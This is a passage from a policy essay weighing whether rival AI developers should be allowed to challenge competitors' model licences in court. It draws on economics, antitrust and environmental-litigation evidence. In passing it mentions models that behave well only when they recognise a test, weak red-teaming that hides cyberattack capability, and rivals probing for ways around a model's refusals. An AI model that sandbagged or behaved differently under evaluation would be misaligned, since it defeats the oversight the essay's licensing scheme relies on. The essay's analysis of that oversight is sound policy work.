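The economist Clare Leaver argues in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2007) that even honest officials might behave this way. The officials in her model want to serve the public, but they also want to avoid criticism, so they make decisions that keep interest groups quiet and their own mistakes hidden. An earlier version, *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk* (2002), explains that regulators on short contracts will soon need other work, so they care about their professional reputation. Companies know this and publicise the decisions that go against them, but they have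 no reason to publicise mistakes they profit from, so regulators decide in the companies' favour more often.

Leaver tested the idea on state electricity regulators, who serve longer terms in some states than in others. The published version of *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* reports that longer terms went with more frequent rate reviews and lower household bills. If regulators mainly grew too friendly with the industry over time, longer terms should have gone with higher bills.

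That is some support for the idea that regulators avoid decisions that companies will complain about, though the evidence is a comparison between states and concerns prices. It also points to a different remedy: giving regulators longer terms so that they worry less about criticism. Letting rivals sue would give them more criticism to worry about. If officials simply want to minimise complaints, they might end up siding with whichever company complains more loudly.

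Some agencies may lean towards refusal instead. Critics of the Food and Drug Administration have long argued that it is too cautious, because the public sees the patients injured by an approved drug but never finds out who would have benefited from a delayed one. An AI regulator might be cautious for the same reason, since a disaster involving a licensed model would end careers. But officials would fear this only if they expected the disaster to happen while they were in office and to be traced to their review. An official who approves a model that slightly raises a rare risk may never face any consequences, while one who refuses a licence will soon hear from the developer's lawyers. A bias towards approval is therefore most plausible for unlikely or slow-moving harms.

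### Rivals as enforcers

American courts have long accepted that a company suing for selfish reasons can serve the public. The Supreme Court suggested in a single sentence of Sanders Brothers that Congress "may have" had this in mind when it let injured rivals appeal, and a lower court soon developed the idea further.

In *Associated Industries v. Ickes* (1943), an association of New York businesses, many of them large users of coal, challenged a federal increase in minimum coal prices. The increase added 20 cents a ton in the area that included New York, and the association asked the Second Circuit to cancel it. The government agreed that Congress had meant to protect consumers, but argued that only the Bituminous Coal Consumers' Counsel, an official who had not sued, could represent them in court. Judge Jerome Frank let the association go ahead. He reasoned that Congress could authorise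 private parties to sue on the public's behalf even if they had their own reasons for doing so, and he called them "private attorneys general". The Supreme Court later set the ruling aside because the dispute had become moot, but lawyers still use the phrase.

The coal case shows why letting rivals sue over AI approvals is appealing. A government official charged with protecting the public may do nothing, and a safety agency will not sue itself over a lax approval. But the association was a better stand-in for the public than a rival developer would be, because its members wanted cheaper coal, as other consumers did. A rival developer wants fewer competing models on the market, so its suit would help the public only when the model it attacked was unsafe.

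*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) gives a more general account of why lawmakers might rely on complaints. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress inspects a sample of what an agency does, looking for trouble. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions and complain to the agency, the courts or Congress itself. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that what many scholars saw as neglect of oversight was a sensible preference for fire alarms. They reasoned that patrols use much of Congress's time on decisions that have harmed nobody and still miss many harmful ones.

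A right to sue over AI licences would help rivals draw attention to safety problems, and much of its effect would come before any lawsuit. Suppose a rival told the agency that an applicant had tested its safeguards on an older version of the model. Because a court might later ask how the agency's staff had dealt with the objection, they would have to look into it and write down an answer. If the objection was right, they could get the problem fixed before the model was released. Rivals could probably do most good at this stage, since a court would not redo the safety assessment itself.

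In *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, the political scientist Kathleen Bawn points out that the groups that raise the alarm are, by definition, the ones the agency's decisions affect, so Congress hears about the problems that matter to them. When Congress makes it easier for a group to complain, it also gives that group more influence over the agency. A licensing law that let only rival developers sue would in effect choose them to speak for the public.

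### How opposing parties bring out evidence

Fire alarms are useful only if the agency learns something from the complaints. Economists have studied when this happens, using simplified models in which a decision maker gets its information from people with a stake in the outcome. Milgrom and Roberts's *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1985, journal version 1986) models parties who can withhold evidence but cannot fake it.

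Suppose a law allows the release of a model that has failed no more than one safety test. A developer runs five tests, its model fails two, and it sends the agency only the three good results. If the agency knows that there were five tests, it will guess why two are missing and refuse the licence without a rival's help. This matches Milgrom and Roberts's finding that competition may be unnecessary when the decision maker is well informed and thinks carefully about what each party wants.

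But suppose the agency does not know how many tests the developer ran. It sees three passes and no failures, and grants the licence. A rival that had run the same tests on a preview of the model would submit the two failures, and the agency would refuse the licence. If the model had passed all five, the developer would have submitted all five results and the rival would have had nothing to add. Whatever the truth is, one of the two companies wants the agency to know it. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica describe this as the key condition in Milgrom and Roberts's work.

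When that condition holds, even an agency that knows little and believes whatever evidence it sees can reach the right answer. Otherwise, Milgrom and Roberts find that competition is generally not enough, and a poorly informed agency would also have to be sceptical and ask what both sides might be leaving out.

In the example, the companies already have the evidence. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) considers how to get people to look for it. It explains why an organisation might do better with two biased investigators than with one neutral one if it cannot see how hard they search and can reward them only based on the resulting decision.

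Suppose one official has to look for reasons to approve a product and reasons to refuse it, and earns a bonus if the investigation leads to a clear decision either way. Each search has a 60% chance of finding something, and findings on both sides cancel out. If the official does only one search, the chance of a bonus is 60%. If the official does both, exactly one must find something, and the chance of that is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%. The official therefore does better by doing only one search, and the organisation misses whatever the other might have found.

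Now suppose the organisation gives the two searches to two people and pays each a bonus only if their own side wins. The person looking for reasons to refuse wins if their search succeeds and the other fails, which has a 24% chance (0.6 × 0.4), compared with zero if they don't search. If the bonus is large enough, both will search.

In a licensing case, the applicant argues for approval, but nobody has the job of arguing against it. The agency's staff have to look for problems while also keeping applications moving. A rival would argue against approval at its own expense. However, its incentives would differ from those in Dewatripont and Tirole's account, where the organisation sets rewards to bring out useful evidence. A rival's reward would come from the market, and it would gain as much from stopping a safe model as from stopping a dangerous one. The agency would have to judge from the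 evidence whether the model was dangerous. It could instead pay an independent team with no sales at stake to argue against each licence.

### What a competitor knows

The Supreme Court has said that competitors sometimes know more than regulators. POM Wonderful, a pomegranate juice maker, sued Coca-Cola in 2008 over a drink prominently labelled "pomegranate blueberry" that contained 0.3% pomegranate juice and 0.2% blueberry juice. Coca-Cola argued that companies that followed the Food and Drug Administration's detailed rules for naming juice blends could not be sued for false advertising under the Lanham Act. The Court unanimously rejected that argument in *POM Wonderful v. Coca-Cola* (2014).

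The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not approve juice labels in advance, and admitted that it did not act against every bad one. *POM Wonderful LLC v. Coca-Cola Co* (Tushnet, 2014) reports the US Supreme Court's view that competitors may notice unfair practices much sooner than FDA officials do, and judge them more accurately. The Court thought that private suits and public regulation would work better together than either alone.

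But in March 2016, after a legal battle of nearly eight years, a jury unanimously found for Coca-Cola, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2016). In POM's similar case against Welch's, the jury agreed that the label was deceptive but found that POM had not proved any lost sales (Arnold & Porter, *For Whom Is POM Wonderful?*, 2014). A company may know a lot about a rival's product and still fail to persuade a jury that the product is misleading or that the company has lost money.

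The ruling also gives only indirect support to challenges over safety. POM sued Coca-Cola directly and did not ask a court to cancel a government decision. The Court praised competitors' knowledge of marketing and how customers react to it. It contrasted the Lanham Act, which protects businesses from unfair competition, with the food and drug law, which protects public health and which private companies cannot enforce. It also distinguished juice labels from drug labels, which the agency approves in advance, and an AI licence would be more like a drug label.

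Still, the point about knowledge may apply more strongly to AI than to juice. A frontier model's test results depend heavily on how the developer tested it. If the testers give up after a few simple prompts, a model can seem unable to help with a cyberattack that it would carry out for a more persistent user. An outsider reading the safety report may not notice this, but an engineer who has spent months running the same kind of test on a similar model is more likely to see that a score is suspiciously low, or that the developer spent too little time attacking its own safeguards.

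A rival could also test a competitor's product once it was on sale. If the developer had told the agency that its model refused certain dangerous requests, the rival could try to get around the refusals and send the agency any prompts that worked. It would have fewer chances to do this before a first release, when a licence would matter most. It might have to rely on a limited preview, an older model or the published part of an evaluator's report, and the developer's terms of service might forbid some of the testing.

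Government testers and private evaluators also have these skills, and under some proposals they would see confidential material that a rival would not. How much rivals could add would depend on how good those testers and evaluators were. An agency with skilled staff, full access and a clear idea of which tests to ask for would be close to the well-informed decision maker in Milgrom and Roberts's work, who may not need competing parties at all. If the agency was short of experts, which is a real danger when developers can pay them so much more, a rival's objections could be among the best information it got.

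### When rivals would keep quiet

Competing developers can share an interest in keeping a safety problem from the regulator. Suppose a developer finds a weakness in a rival's safeguards and knows that its own model has the same weakness. Delaying the rival's release by a few months would be worth $200 million to the developer, but it would lose $500 million if the agency then found the problem in its own model and refused its next licence. Reporting the weakness would pay only if the developer thought the chance of that refusal was below 40%. The chance would probably be higher, because an agency that had just refused one model over a flaw would be likely to check the others.

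In terms of the earlier example, nobody would want the truth known, so the agency would grant both licences. Rivals are therefore most useful when one company is doing worse than the others, because a developer that has already paid to fix a problem has a strong reason to point out that a competitor has not. If the whole industry is failing, rivals may be no use. For instance, if no developer could reliably detect a model that behaved well only while it was being tested, none would gain by asking the agency to refuse licences until one could. Some of the most serious AI risks may be like this, since developers use similar methods and face the same unsolved problems.

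The agency also has to check what a rival tells it. If the rival submits prompts that got around a model's refusals, the agency's staff can easily check them by typing them in. A claim that the developer's testers should have tried harder is more difficult to check. The developer's experts would say the testers had done enough, the rival's experts would disagree, and the agency might not know whom to believe. To prove its point, the rival might have to show the agency a better test of its own, which could give away valuable research.

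This kind of cost can reverse the argument for competition. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) studies parties who each hold different evidence about the same question and can withhold it but cannot lie. If disclosing evidence costs nothing, each party reveals as much as it would alone. If disclosure is expensive, adding another party makes the first one reveal less, even when the two want opposite outcomes.

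Suppose an agency would be 70% confident that a developer's model is safe if it saw the developer's evidence, but only 60% confident if the developer kept quiet. Suppose also that preparing the evidence and revealing trade secrets would hurt the developer as much as the extra ten points of confidence would help it. The developer then has nothing to gain or lose by disclosing.

Then a rival enters the process. The developer believes that 70% is about right, so it expects the rival's involvement to move the agency, on average, closer to that figure, say from 60% to 63%. It expects this even if the rival would come forward only with bad news, because the agency will take the rival's silence as a good sign. Keeping quiet now leaves the developer with 63 points, while disclosing still leaves it with 60 after the cost of disclosure, so it withholds its evidence. In some of the cases that Kartik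 and colleagues work out, the decision maker loses more from the withheld evidence than it gains from hearing the extra party. They regard the result as a caution for people who defend adversarial procedures as a way to bring out information.

The effect reverses if developers lose more by hiding evidence than by disclosing it. Suppose a developer's evidence would leave the agency only 50% confident, while silence would leave it 60% confident, and the developer considers the risk of being caught hiding evidence as bad as losing ten points of confidence. On its own, the developer could again go either way. A rival's involvement would probably pull the agency's confidence after silence down towards 50%, so the developer would disclose rather than take the risk. Kartik and colleagues find that the decision maker always benefits from an extra party in this case. Their example of such a penalty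 is the $70 million fine that US regulators imposed on Honda in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of claims of deaths and injuries over 11 years. By the same logic, rivals would help an AI regulator more if developers had to hand over all their test results and faced a large fine for leaving any out.

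## The case that suits by rivals would slow review without making it safer

Even when a rival's safety complaint is honest, someone at the agency has to answer it, and that person would often be one of the few engineers who can test a frontier model.

Suppose an agency has 30 such engineers, and each licence review occupies six of them for two months. The agency can review 30 models a year. If it expects lawsuits and has the engineers spend a third month on each review writing up their choices, it can review only 20. If developers still submit 30, the agency has to delay some reviews or cut the testing from two months to one. The engineers spend the extra month on every application, including those that nobody takes to court.

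The agency would have good reason to do the extra writing. It can't add new reasons in court, and a single unexplained choice can lose the case. Since unnecessary pages only take up staff time, its lawyers will want every reason written down before it issues the licence.

The prospect of a lawsuit could also change what the agency decides. Suppose a model passes every test on the agency's list, but an engineer suspects it behaved well because it recognised the tests. If the agency refuses the licence on that suspicion, the developer will sue. If the engineer writes the suspicion down and the agency grants the licence anyway, a rival can quote the memo in court. The agency's lawyers would therefore prefer a fixed list of tests, clear pass marks and few written doubts. But models improve so quickly that a fixed list could soon be out of date, and the agency would have to justify every change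 to it.

### Did lawsuits slow down federal rulemaking?

Legal scholars have argued about a similar problem since 1990, when E. Donald Elliott described federal rulemaking as "ossified". An agency usually makes a rule by publishing a proposal, inviting comments and then publishing a final version with its reasons. McGarity (1992), in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, argued that extra procedures and outside review had made this process so burdensome that agencies were looking for less open ways to make policy. An AI agency might do the same by telling a developer informally that an update needs no licence, which would leave rivals with no decision to challenge.

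McGarity blamed presidents and Congress as well as the courts. But McGarity later wrote in the Center for Progressive Reform's *The Human Cost of Regulatory Ossification* that judges had made agencies take "great pains" over the technical basis of their rules.

*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) is the main attempt to measure the effect. Yackee and Yackee collected 2,718 final rules that the Department of the Interior issued between 1950 and 1990, on subjects such as endangered species, grazing and national parks, and matched them to the original proposals. They compared the years up to 1975 with the years after, when ossification had supposedly set in. The department issued over 50% more rules a year in the later period and finished 88% of its proposals, compared with 89% before.

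Rulemaking did become slower. About 90% of the earlier proposals became final rules within a year, compared with 65% of the later ones. Some of the extra time went into explanation, and the average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014. In 1959 the service could just say that it had considered "all relevant matters presented". In 1986 it wrote nearly 6,000 words answering comments on a rule about signs and structures in Lafayette Park in Washington. The Yackees suggest that the later rules may also have been better.

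Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, accepted the data but argued that ossification affects only the hundred or so high-stakes rules each year, and that most of Interior's rules were not among them. The Yackees also measured time only from when the department published its proposal. A study of 90 rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had found that the agency spent an average of four years preparing a proposal and only a year and a half turning it into a final rule. Pierce added that courts had already slowed rulemaking before 1975, so comparing rules from before and after that year could not detect the change. But Pierce conceded that nobody had systematically studied the high-stakes rules.

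Losing in court did less damage than the theory might suggest. The Yackees describe a study by William Jordan of 61 rules that the D.C. Circuit sent back to agencies between 1985 and 1995. In all but five cases, the agency recovered all or part of what it had wanted, often just by explaining the rule better. Johnson, in *Ossification's Demise*, found that the EPA generally finished rules within two years of proposing them, but warned that the agency might have looked faster because it was avoiding contentious ones.

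A frontier AI licence would be contentious and have high stakes, so the average speed of Interior's rules is weak evidence of how long one would take. Pierce's evidence is more relevant, but it is thin and doesn't separate the effect of lawsuits from the effects of White House review or new laws. It also concerns rules, which an agency can put off or abandon more easily than a licence application, because an applicant is demanding an answer.

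Pierce also offers an example of safety regulation without lawsuits. In 1852, when steamboat boilers often exploded, Congress created a board that could set boiler standards and license the people who ran the boilers. No federal court could review its actions, and Pierce says that within five years it had done what was needed to reduce the explosions. Explosions were common enough for the board to see whether its rules were working, an advantage that an AI regulator would lack.

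### What happened when outsiders sued over projects

Environmental law is a closer comparison, since outsiders sue over the approval of particular projects. The National Environmental Policy Act, which became law in 1970, requires federal agencies to study the effects of their major decisions and to write an environmental impact statement for the projects likely to do the most damage. In the summer of 1971, state highway departments drafted 423 of these statements, most of them under 15 pages, according to *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023). The statement for an 88-mile railway in Utah recently ran to 3,600 pages (Washington Legal Foundation, 2025), and the D.C. Circuit still found it inadequate.

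The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). According to SCOTUSblog, Justice Kavanaugh wrote that intrusive courts had led "litigation-averse agencies" to take ever more time and write ever longer statements. The argument against competitor challenges is almost the same, though his account is a judge's explanation, not a measurement.

The Breakthrough Institute's *The Procedural Hangover* tried to measure the burden of litigation in more than 1,400 court cases. The median project spent a year and seven months in litigation, and 7% spent more than six years. Only 26% of rulings found a flaw and ordered the agency to redo its work. The institute, which wants to change the law, concluded that most of the suits obstruct projects without improving them.

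Eric Biber, an environmental law specialist, disputes that conclusion in Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025). The database leaves out cases that ended without a published decision, which may have been shorter. A low success rate doesn't prove that the losing suits had no merit. The institute looked only at projects that went to court, so it could not tell whether the threat of a lawsuit had improved the others.

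Resources for the Future's *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* comes closer to the comparison Biber wanted, because it includes wind and solar projects that nobody sued over. On average, the sued and unsued projects took about equally long to develop, though lawsuits contributed to the end of three projects and badly delayed six more. But four of the solar projects were already producing power when the appeals courts ruled.

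The same researchers found no new suits against the Bureau of Land Management's wind and solar reviews after early 2014. Opponents had mostly lost in court, so they may have decided to negotiate instead. The bureau and the developers may also have learned to consult local groups earlier and avoid sensitive land. If so, the lawsuits improved later reviews even though the plaintiffs lost. That possibility is the best reason in this record to doubt that suits only cause delay.

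### A case can outlast the model

In the year to September 2025, the D.C. Circuit took a median of 17.1 months to decide an appeal from an agency, compared with 13.7 months for all the regional appeals courts, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-4C*. A case that has to begin in a district court, as CME's did, can take longer.

Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to November 18, 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At that pace, it would release about 42 more during a typical D.C. Circuit appeal. Earlier in the year, it took 106 days to release four of its cheaper Flash models, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026), or about 20 per appeal.

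These counts exaggerate the problem, since many releases are small upgrades that a sensible law would not subject to a full review. Gemini 4 Neon, the last of the four models in those seven weeks, scored only one point above its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' index. Flagship models also arrive late. Google promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June and had still not released it in early September. But even if a developer put out only one major model every six months, it would have released two successors by the time the court ruled on the first.

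If the first model stayed on sale throughout the lawsuit, the ruling would do little to protect the public from it. The ruling would be useful for correcting how the agency handled later models, but by then the agency might have made the same mistake two more times. Courts can sometimes decide a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur and would always end before a court could hear it.

If the court instead suspended the licence at the start, a 17-month wait could be longer than the model's commercial life. The developer might give up on the model before the court decided whether the agency was wrong, so the early ruling on suspension would often determine the outcome.

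### When people want the delay

This section has treated delay as a drawback, but many people want AI development to slow down. The Sanders and Casar bill would pause it, and Amodei has proposed a waiting period. Someone who shares these aims might welcome a suit that held up a model for six months, even if its legal argument was weak. Outside researchers could use the time to study the model. If it was good at finding software flaws, companies could fix their systems before attackers got hold of it. If the model was dangerous, the delay could prevent harm that might be permanent, and the developer could recover from the late release.

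This is a serious argument, but a rival's lawsuit delays only one company. Suppose one developer's model is ready in January and a competitor's equally capable model is ready in March. If a suit holds up the first model until July, its developer loses six months, but the public still gets a model of that ability in March, two months later than it otherwise would have. The first developer might also keep using its model internally to build the next one, unless the licence covered internal use.

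Delay can also prolong a danger that the delayed project is meant to reduce. In 2013 an environmental group sued over a plan to thin and burn about 7,000 acres of a California forest, arguing that the Forest Service had not properly considered the northern spotted owl. A court found the review inadequate in 2017, the agency added to it, and an appeals court ruled in the agency's favour in 2019. The next year, before the work had properly begun, the largest fire in California's history burned the whole area. The Breakthrough Institute uses the case to criticise the lawsuit, though it admits that nobody can know how much the thinning would have helped. A rival's suit could similarly hold up an update that fixes a weakness in an AI model people are already using.

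Whether delay is worthwhile also depends on which models are delayed. Environmental suits do concentrate on projects with large effects. Full impact statements make up 1% of reviews but account for 37% of the district court rulings that the Breakthrough Institute counted. But if fossil fuels do the most harm, suits against large projects don't fall most often on the most harmful ones. Bennon and Wilson studied 355 large transport and energy projects and found that opponents had sued over nearly two-thirds of the solar projects, half of the pipelines and 38% of the wind farms.

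Haste may explain part of this, since many of the early solar cases concerned projects that the government had fast-tracked, and the plaintiffs complained that the reviews were inadequate. An inadequate review would be a good reason to sue over an AI licence too. But environmental groups brought most of the solar suits, and a rival developer would choose its targets differently, because a delay could be worth more to it than the lawsuit cost. Rivals would probably challenge the most capable models, which threaten their sales and may also be among the most dangerous. But they would have the same motive to sue the market leader even if its safeguards were the best in the industry, and little commercial reason to challenge a small company's model with weak safeguards and few customers.

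### Would deadlines solve the problem?

Congress could limit how long the agency and the courts may take. Since 2023, agencies have generally had two years to finish an environmental impact statement and one year for a shorter assessment, according to the Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA insights* (2026). But an agency that can't meet its deadline may extend it after consulting the applicant.

Agencies have a poor record of meeting older deadlines. Pierce wrote in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, that agencies rarely meet the deadlines Congress sets for issuing rules. The Endangered Species Act gives the Fish and Wildlife Service a year to act on many of its proposals to protect a species. The Yackees found that the agency finished slightly under 60% of its endangered species rules within a year, though they could not tell which of those rules had a deadline.

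A review deadline can lead to more lawsuits even when the agency meets it. Ruple and Race found in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* that opponents were less likely to challenge an impact statement when the agency had spent longer preparing it. Opponents sued over 13 of the fast-tracked solar and wind projects. If an AI agency had only 60 days to review a model, a rival would probably find more gaps in the agency's file.

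Agencies can save time by leaving some objections for another proceeding, as the court in McAdams allowed. A similar rule for AI might exclude the accusations that matter most for safety from the licence review.

Congress has also told courts to hurry. Under the Communications Act, judges should decide licensing appeals "at the earliest convenient time", yet New World Radio's appeal took about 17 months. In the campaign finance law of 2002, Congress ordered the courts to expedite challenges "to the greatest possible extent". The Supreme Court still did not rule until December 2003, 20 months after the president signed the law, although the case was much larger than a dispute over one licence would be.

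The FRONTIER Act would require the court to set a schedule within ten days, but not to rule by a certain date. Congress could add a deadline for the ruling, but judges would then have less time to understand a technical file and might defer to the agency more readily. The 30 engineers would still spend a month writing up each review, because they would have to do that before anyone sued.

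## The case that companies would use the suits to hold rivals back

A lawsuit that takes months burdens the agency and the company whose licence is in dispute, but the delay can be worth a great deal to the company that sued. On this view, a developer would challenge a rival's licence if it expected to make more money from delaying the rival's model than the lawsuit would cost. A real safety flaw would matter to that decision only because it improved the developer's odds in court, and a clerical mistake in the agency's file might improve them just as much.

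### Raising rivals' costs

Economists call this kind of tactic raising rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman's 1983 paper of that name compares it with predatory pricing, where a company sells at a loss to drive out a competitor and hopes to earn the money back later. A large company that tries this loses money faster than its victim and may never recover it. Raising a rival's costs can pay off at once, even if the rival survives, because a company with higher costs sells less. It can also be cheap. For example, a compulsory product standard may shut out competitors and cost almost nothing to a company that already meets it.

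*Exclusion and Antitrust* describes a case in which the aluminium producer Alcoa allegedly signed contracts with electric utilities in 1914 that barred them from supplying power to its rivals. Alcoa wanted to raise its rivals' costs so that it could charge more for its own aluminium, rather than to get electricity for itself.

In Salop and Scheffman's model, a dominant company profits from raising its rivals' costs if the market price rises by more than its own average cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company has half the market, and that when the price rises by 1%, customers buy 1% less and smaller companies sell 2% more. If the smaller companies' cost per unit rises by $10, the dominant company can charge about $5 more and still sell the same volume. It gains as long as its own average cost rises by less than that.

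Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that earlier theory concentrated on costs that grow with output, which legal fees mostly don't. A company pays roughly the same to defend its licence whether it has a thousand customers or a million, so the expense gives it little reason to raise its prices. It might still keep a small company out of the market, if the company expected to spend more on the lawsuit than it would earn. A suit that gets the licence suspended does more damage, because the rival then can't sell at all.

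A company protecting a dominant position may gain more from that delay than the newcomer loses. Suppose a developer earns $100 million a month while it has a market to itself. If a rival enters and prices fall, the first developer earns $40 million and the rival $30 million. Each month of delay is then worth $60 million to the first developer and costs the rival $30 million. Customers pay the difference through higher prices. The rival couldn't profitably pay the first developer enough to drop the lawsuit. Companies in other industries have paid objectors to withdraw, but such a deal makes sense only when the newcomer would lose more from the delay than the objector would gain.

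This reasoning fits a market with one leader better than frontier AI, where several developers sell similar models. If a court delayed one company's release, its customers would divide among the others. The company that sued would pay the whole legal bill and get only a share of the sales its rival lost.

### What a suit might be worth

The arithmetic is simple enough for any company's finance department:

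Expected gain = m(qT + pR) − C

Here m is the monthly profit the company protects while its rival is off the market, q is the chance that a court suspends the approval at the start, and T is the length of the case in months. p is the chance that the court eventually cancels the approval, R is the number of months the rival then needs to get a new one, and C is the legal cost.

In an invented example, a developer would protect $50 million for each month its suit kept a rival off the market. The case would last 12 months and cost the developer $5 million. The developer has a 5% chance of winning a stay for those 12 months, which gives an average of 0.6 months of protection. It also has a 10% chance of getting the approval cancelled, which adds another 0.6 months on average because a new approval would take six months. Those 1.2 months are worth $60 million, so the developer expects to gain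 $55 million after legal costs.

The company will probably lose its $5 million. If the chances of a stay and a cancellation are independent, about 86% of such suits end with neither. But a large company can afford to lose several suits, because on average it gets back $12 for every dollar it spends. It would break even if the suit kept the rival out for an average of three days.

The formula has no term for how dangerous the rival's model is. Danger could still raise p or q if it led the agency to make a legal error or made a judge more willing to suspend the licence.

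But the result is sensitive to how fast the market moves. If the rival replaces the model after six months, under a new licence, a stay would then protect the developer for six months instead of 12, and a cancellation after a year would come too late to matter. The expected gain falls to $10 million. If the developer also shares the rival's lost customers equally with two other companies, it protects only about $17 million a month and just breaks even. A developer might still sue to try to make the agency slower and more cautious with the rival's next licence, but that reward would be much less certain.

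This argument depends on courts being willing to suspend or cancel approvals. If they did neither, suing would cost $5 million and gain nothing except whatever business the rival lost because customers worried about relying on a model with a disputed licence.

Filing an objection with the agency is cheaper than suing and doesn't require a judge's help. Suppose a filing costs $200,000 and has a one-in-five chance of adding two weeks to the review. If each month of delay is worth $50 million to the company, the filing is worth about $4.8 million on average after costs. The company could file several, as the drug maker ViroPharma did when it petitioned the Food and Drug Administration over generic copies of its antibiotic.

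### Why antitrust law seldom punishes these suits

A company that conspired with suppliers to keep a rival off the market for a year would risk an antitrust suit for triple damages, but it would usually be protected if it got the same result by asking the government. Lawyers call this protection the Noerr–Pennington doctrine, after two Supreme Court cases.

The first was the Supreme Court's *Eastern R. Conf. v. Noerr Motors* in 1961. Forty-one Pennsylvania truck operators and their trade association had sued 24 railroads and a public relations firm for conspiring to monopolise long-distance freight. The railroads had run a publicity campaign against the truckers, using propaganda that seemed to come spontaneously from other people. According to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia, Pennsylvania's governor then vetoed a bill that would have let trucks carry heavier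 loads. The Court ruled unanimously for the railroads, holding that people don't lose their right to petition the government because they hope it will hurt their competitors.

In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), a small coal company complained that the miners' union and the largest producers had worked together to drive out small mines. They had persuaded the Secretary of Labor to set a minimum wage for companies selling coal to the Tennessee Valley Authority. The Supreme Court held that joint efforts to influence officials were lawful even if the aim was to eliminate competition. Salop and Scheffman cite the same dispute as an example of raising rivals' costs, because an industry-wide wage contract cost labour-intensive small producers more than mechanised large ones. Companies could lawfully ask an official to impose those wages on others, though a private agreement to impose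 them could break antitrust law.

*California Motor Transport v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972) is closer to a fight over AI licences. One group of truckers accused another of agreeing to oppose its applications for operating rights before state and federal agencies, and of continuing through rehearings and appeals. The Supreme Court extended the protection to filings with agencies and courts, but let the case go ahead. If the defendants had filed a series of baseless objections to keep competitors from getting a hearing, the filings were a "sham" and antitrust law applied.

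The Supreme Court then explained how to tell a sham from a real lawsuit in *Professional Real Estate Investors, Inc. v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc.* (1993). A resort hotel in Palm Springs rented films on videodisc to guests to watch in their rooms. Columbia and seven other studios, which also licensed films to hotels through a cable service, sued for copyright infringement and lost, because the lower courts decided that a hotel room was not a public place. The hotel's owners said the suit was a sham and wanted evidence about its economics, such as whether the studios cared about winning and whether the likely damages could have justified the cost.

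The Court refused and set out a two-part test for deciding whether a suit is a sham. The judge first decides whether the suit is so baseless that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to win. If it is, the judge may consider the company's motive and must decide whether it was trying to hurt a competitor through the legal process itself rather than through the outcome. The studios' suit was not baseless, because another court had accepted a similar argument about video shops with private viewing rooms, so their reasons for suing didn't matter.

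A developer could calculate the $55 million gain, put it in a memo to its lawyers and then sue. If the suit had a plausible legal argument, the memo would make no difference, and the rival might never see it. The Supreme Court set no minimum chance of success, but it said a company may press even a novel claim if a reasonable litigant could see some likelihood of winning. A suit with a 10% chance could well qualify for protection. Any suit that wins is automatically protected, even if the ruling only requires the agency to add a missing explanation.

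The test would be especially easy to meet in the first years of an AI licensing law. No court would have interpreted the law's definitions, so most readings of them would be at least arguable. Reviews would also produce long technical files, in which a careful lawyer could usually find some unexplained choice.

Justice Stevens, joined by Justice O'Connor, agreed that the studios were protected but thought the majority had gone too far. Stevens wrote that a suit might be unreasonable even if it could achieve some insignificant success. That describes the most worrying kind of competitor challenge, in which the company expects to gain a large market advantage even though it will win little in court. The other seven justices did not adopt this reading.

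A company can lose the protection by filing a string of baseless challenges, and lying to a court or agency is riskier than exaggerating to a legislature. Even without the protection, the target has to prove the rest of its antitrust case. If it accused a single company of monopolisation, it would normally have to show that the company had monopoly power or was dangerously close to getting it. That would be hard while several developers of similar size were competing.

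The courts have good reasons to be this tolerant. If wanting to harm a competitor were enough for liability, few companies would dare to sue one. Courts that accept lost business as grounds for a suit could also hardly punish a company for having a financial motive.

### The charge of "regulatory capture"

The Noerr–Pennington doctrine protects both lobbying for a law and suing under one. So far, critics have mostly accused AI companies of self-interested lobbying. "Regulatory capture" usually means that an industry controls the agency meant to regulate it. In the AI debate, people also use the term for laws that large companies support because smaller ones will struggle to comply.

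David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, made this charge against Amodei's November 2026 plan for risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Sacks wrote "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and said they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026), on the blog Political Wire, suggested that the companies might just want to cement their position and block newcomers.

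Fixed compliance costs do weigh more on smaller companies. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales and 20% for one with $100 million. Whether the smaller company has to pay depends on the law's threshold. The FRONTIER Act would require outside audits only from companies with billions of dollars in revenue and spending. In October Sacks attacked a draft bill written by Anthropic that would treat models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations as frontier models, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

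*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, confirming that the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices. Cimino said policymakers had wanted to see what Anthropic's published proposals would look like as a bill. That is ordinary lobbying, but a company that helped to write a licensing law would also be well placed to find arguments against its rivals' licences.

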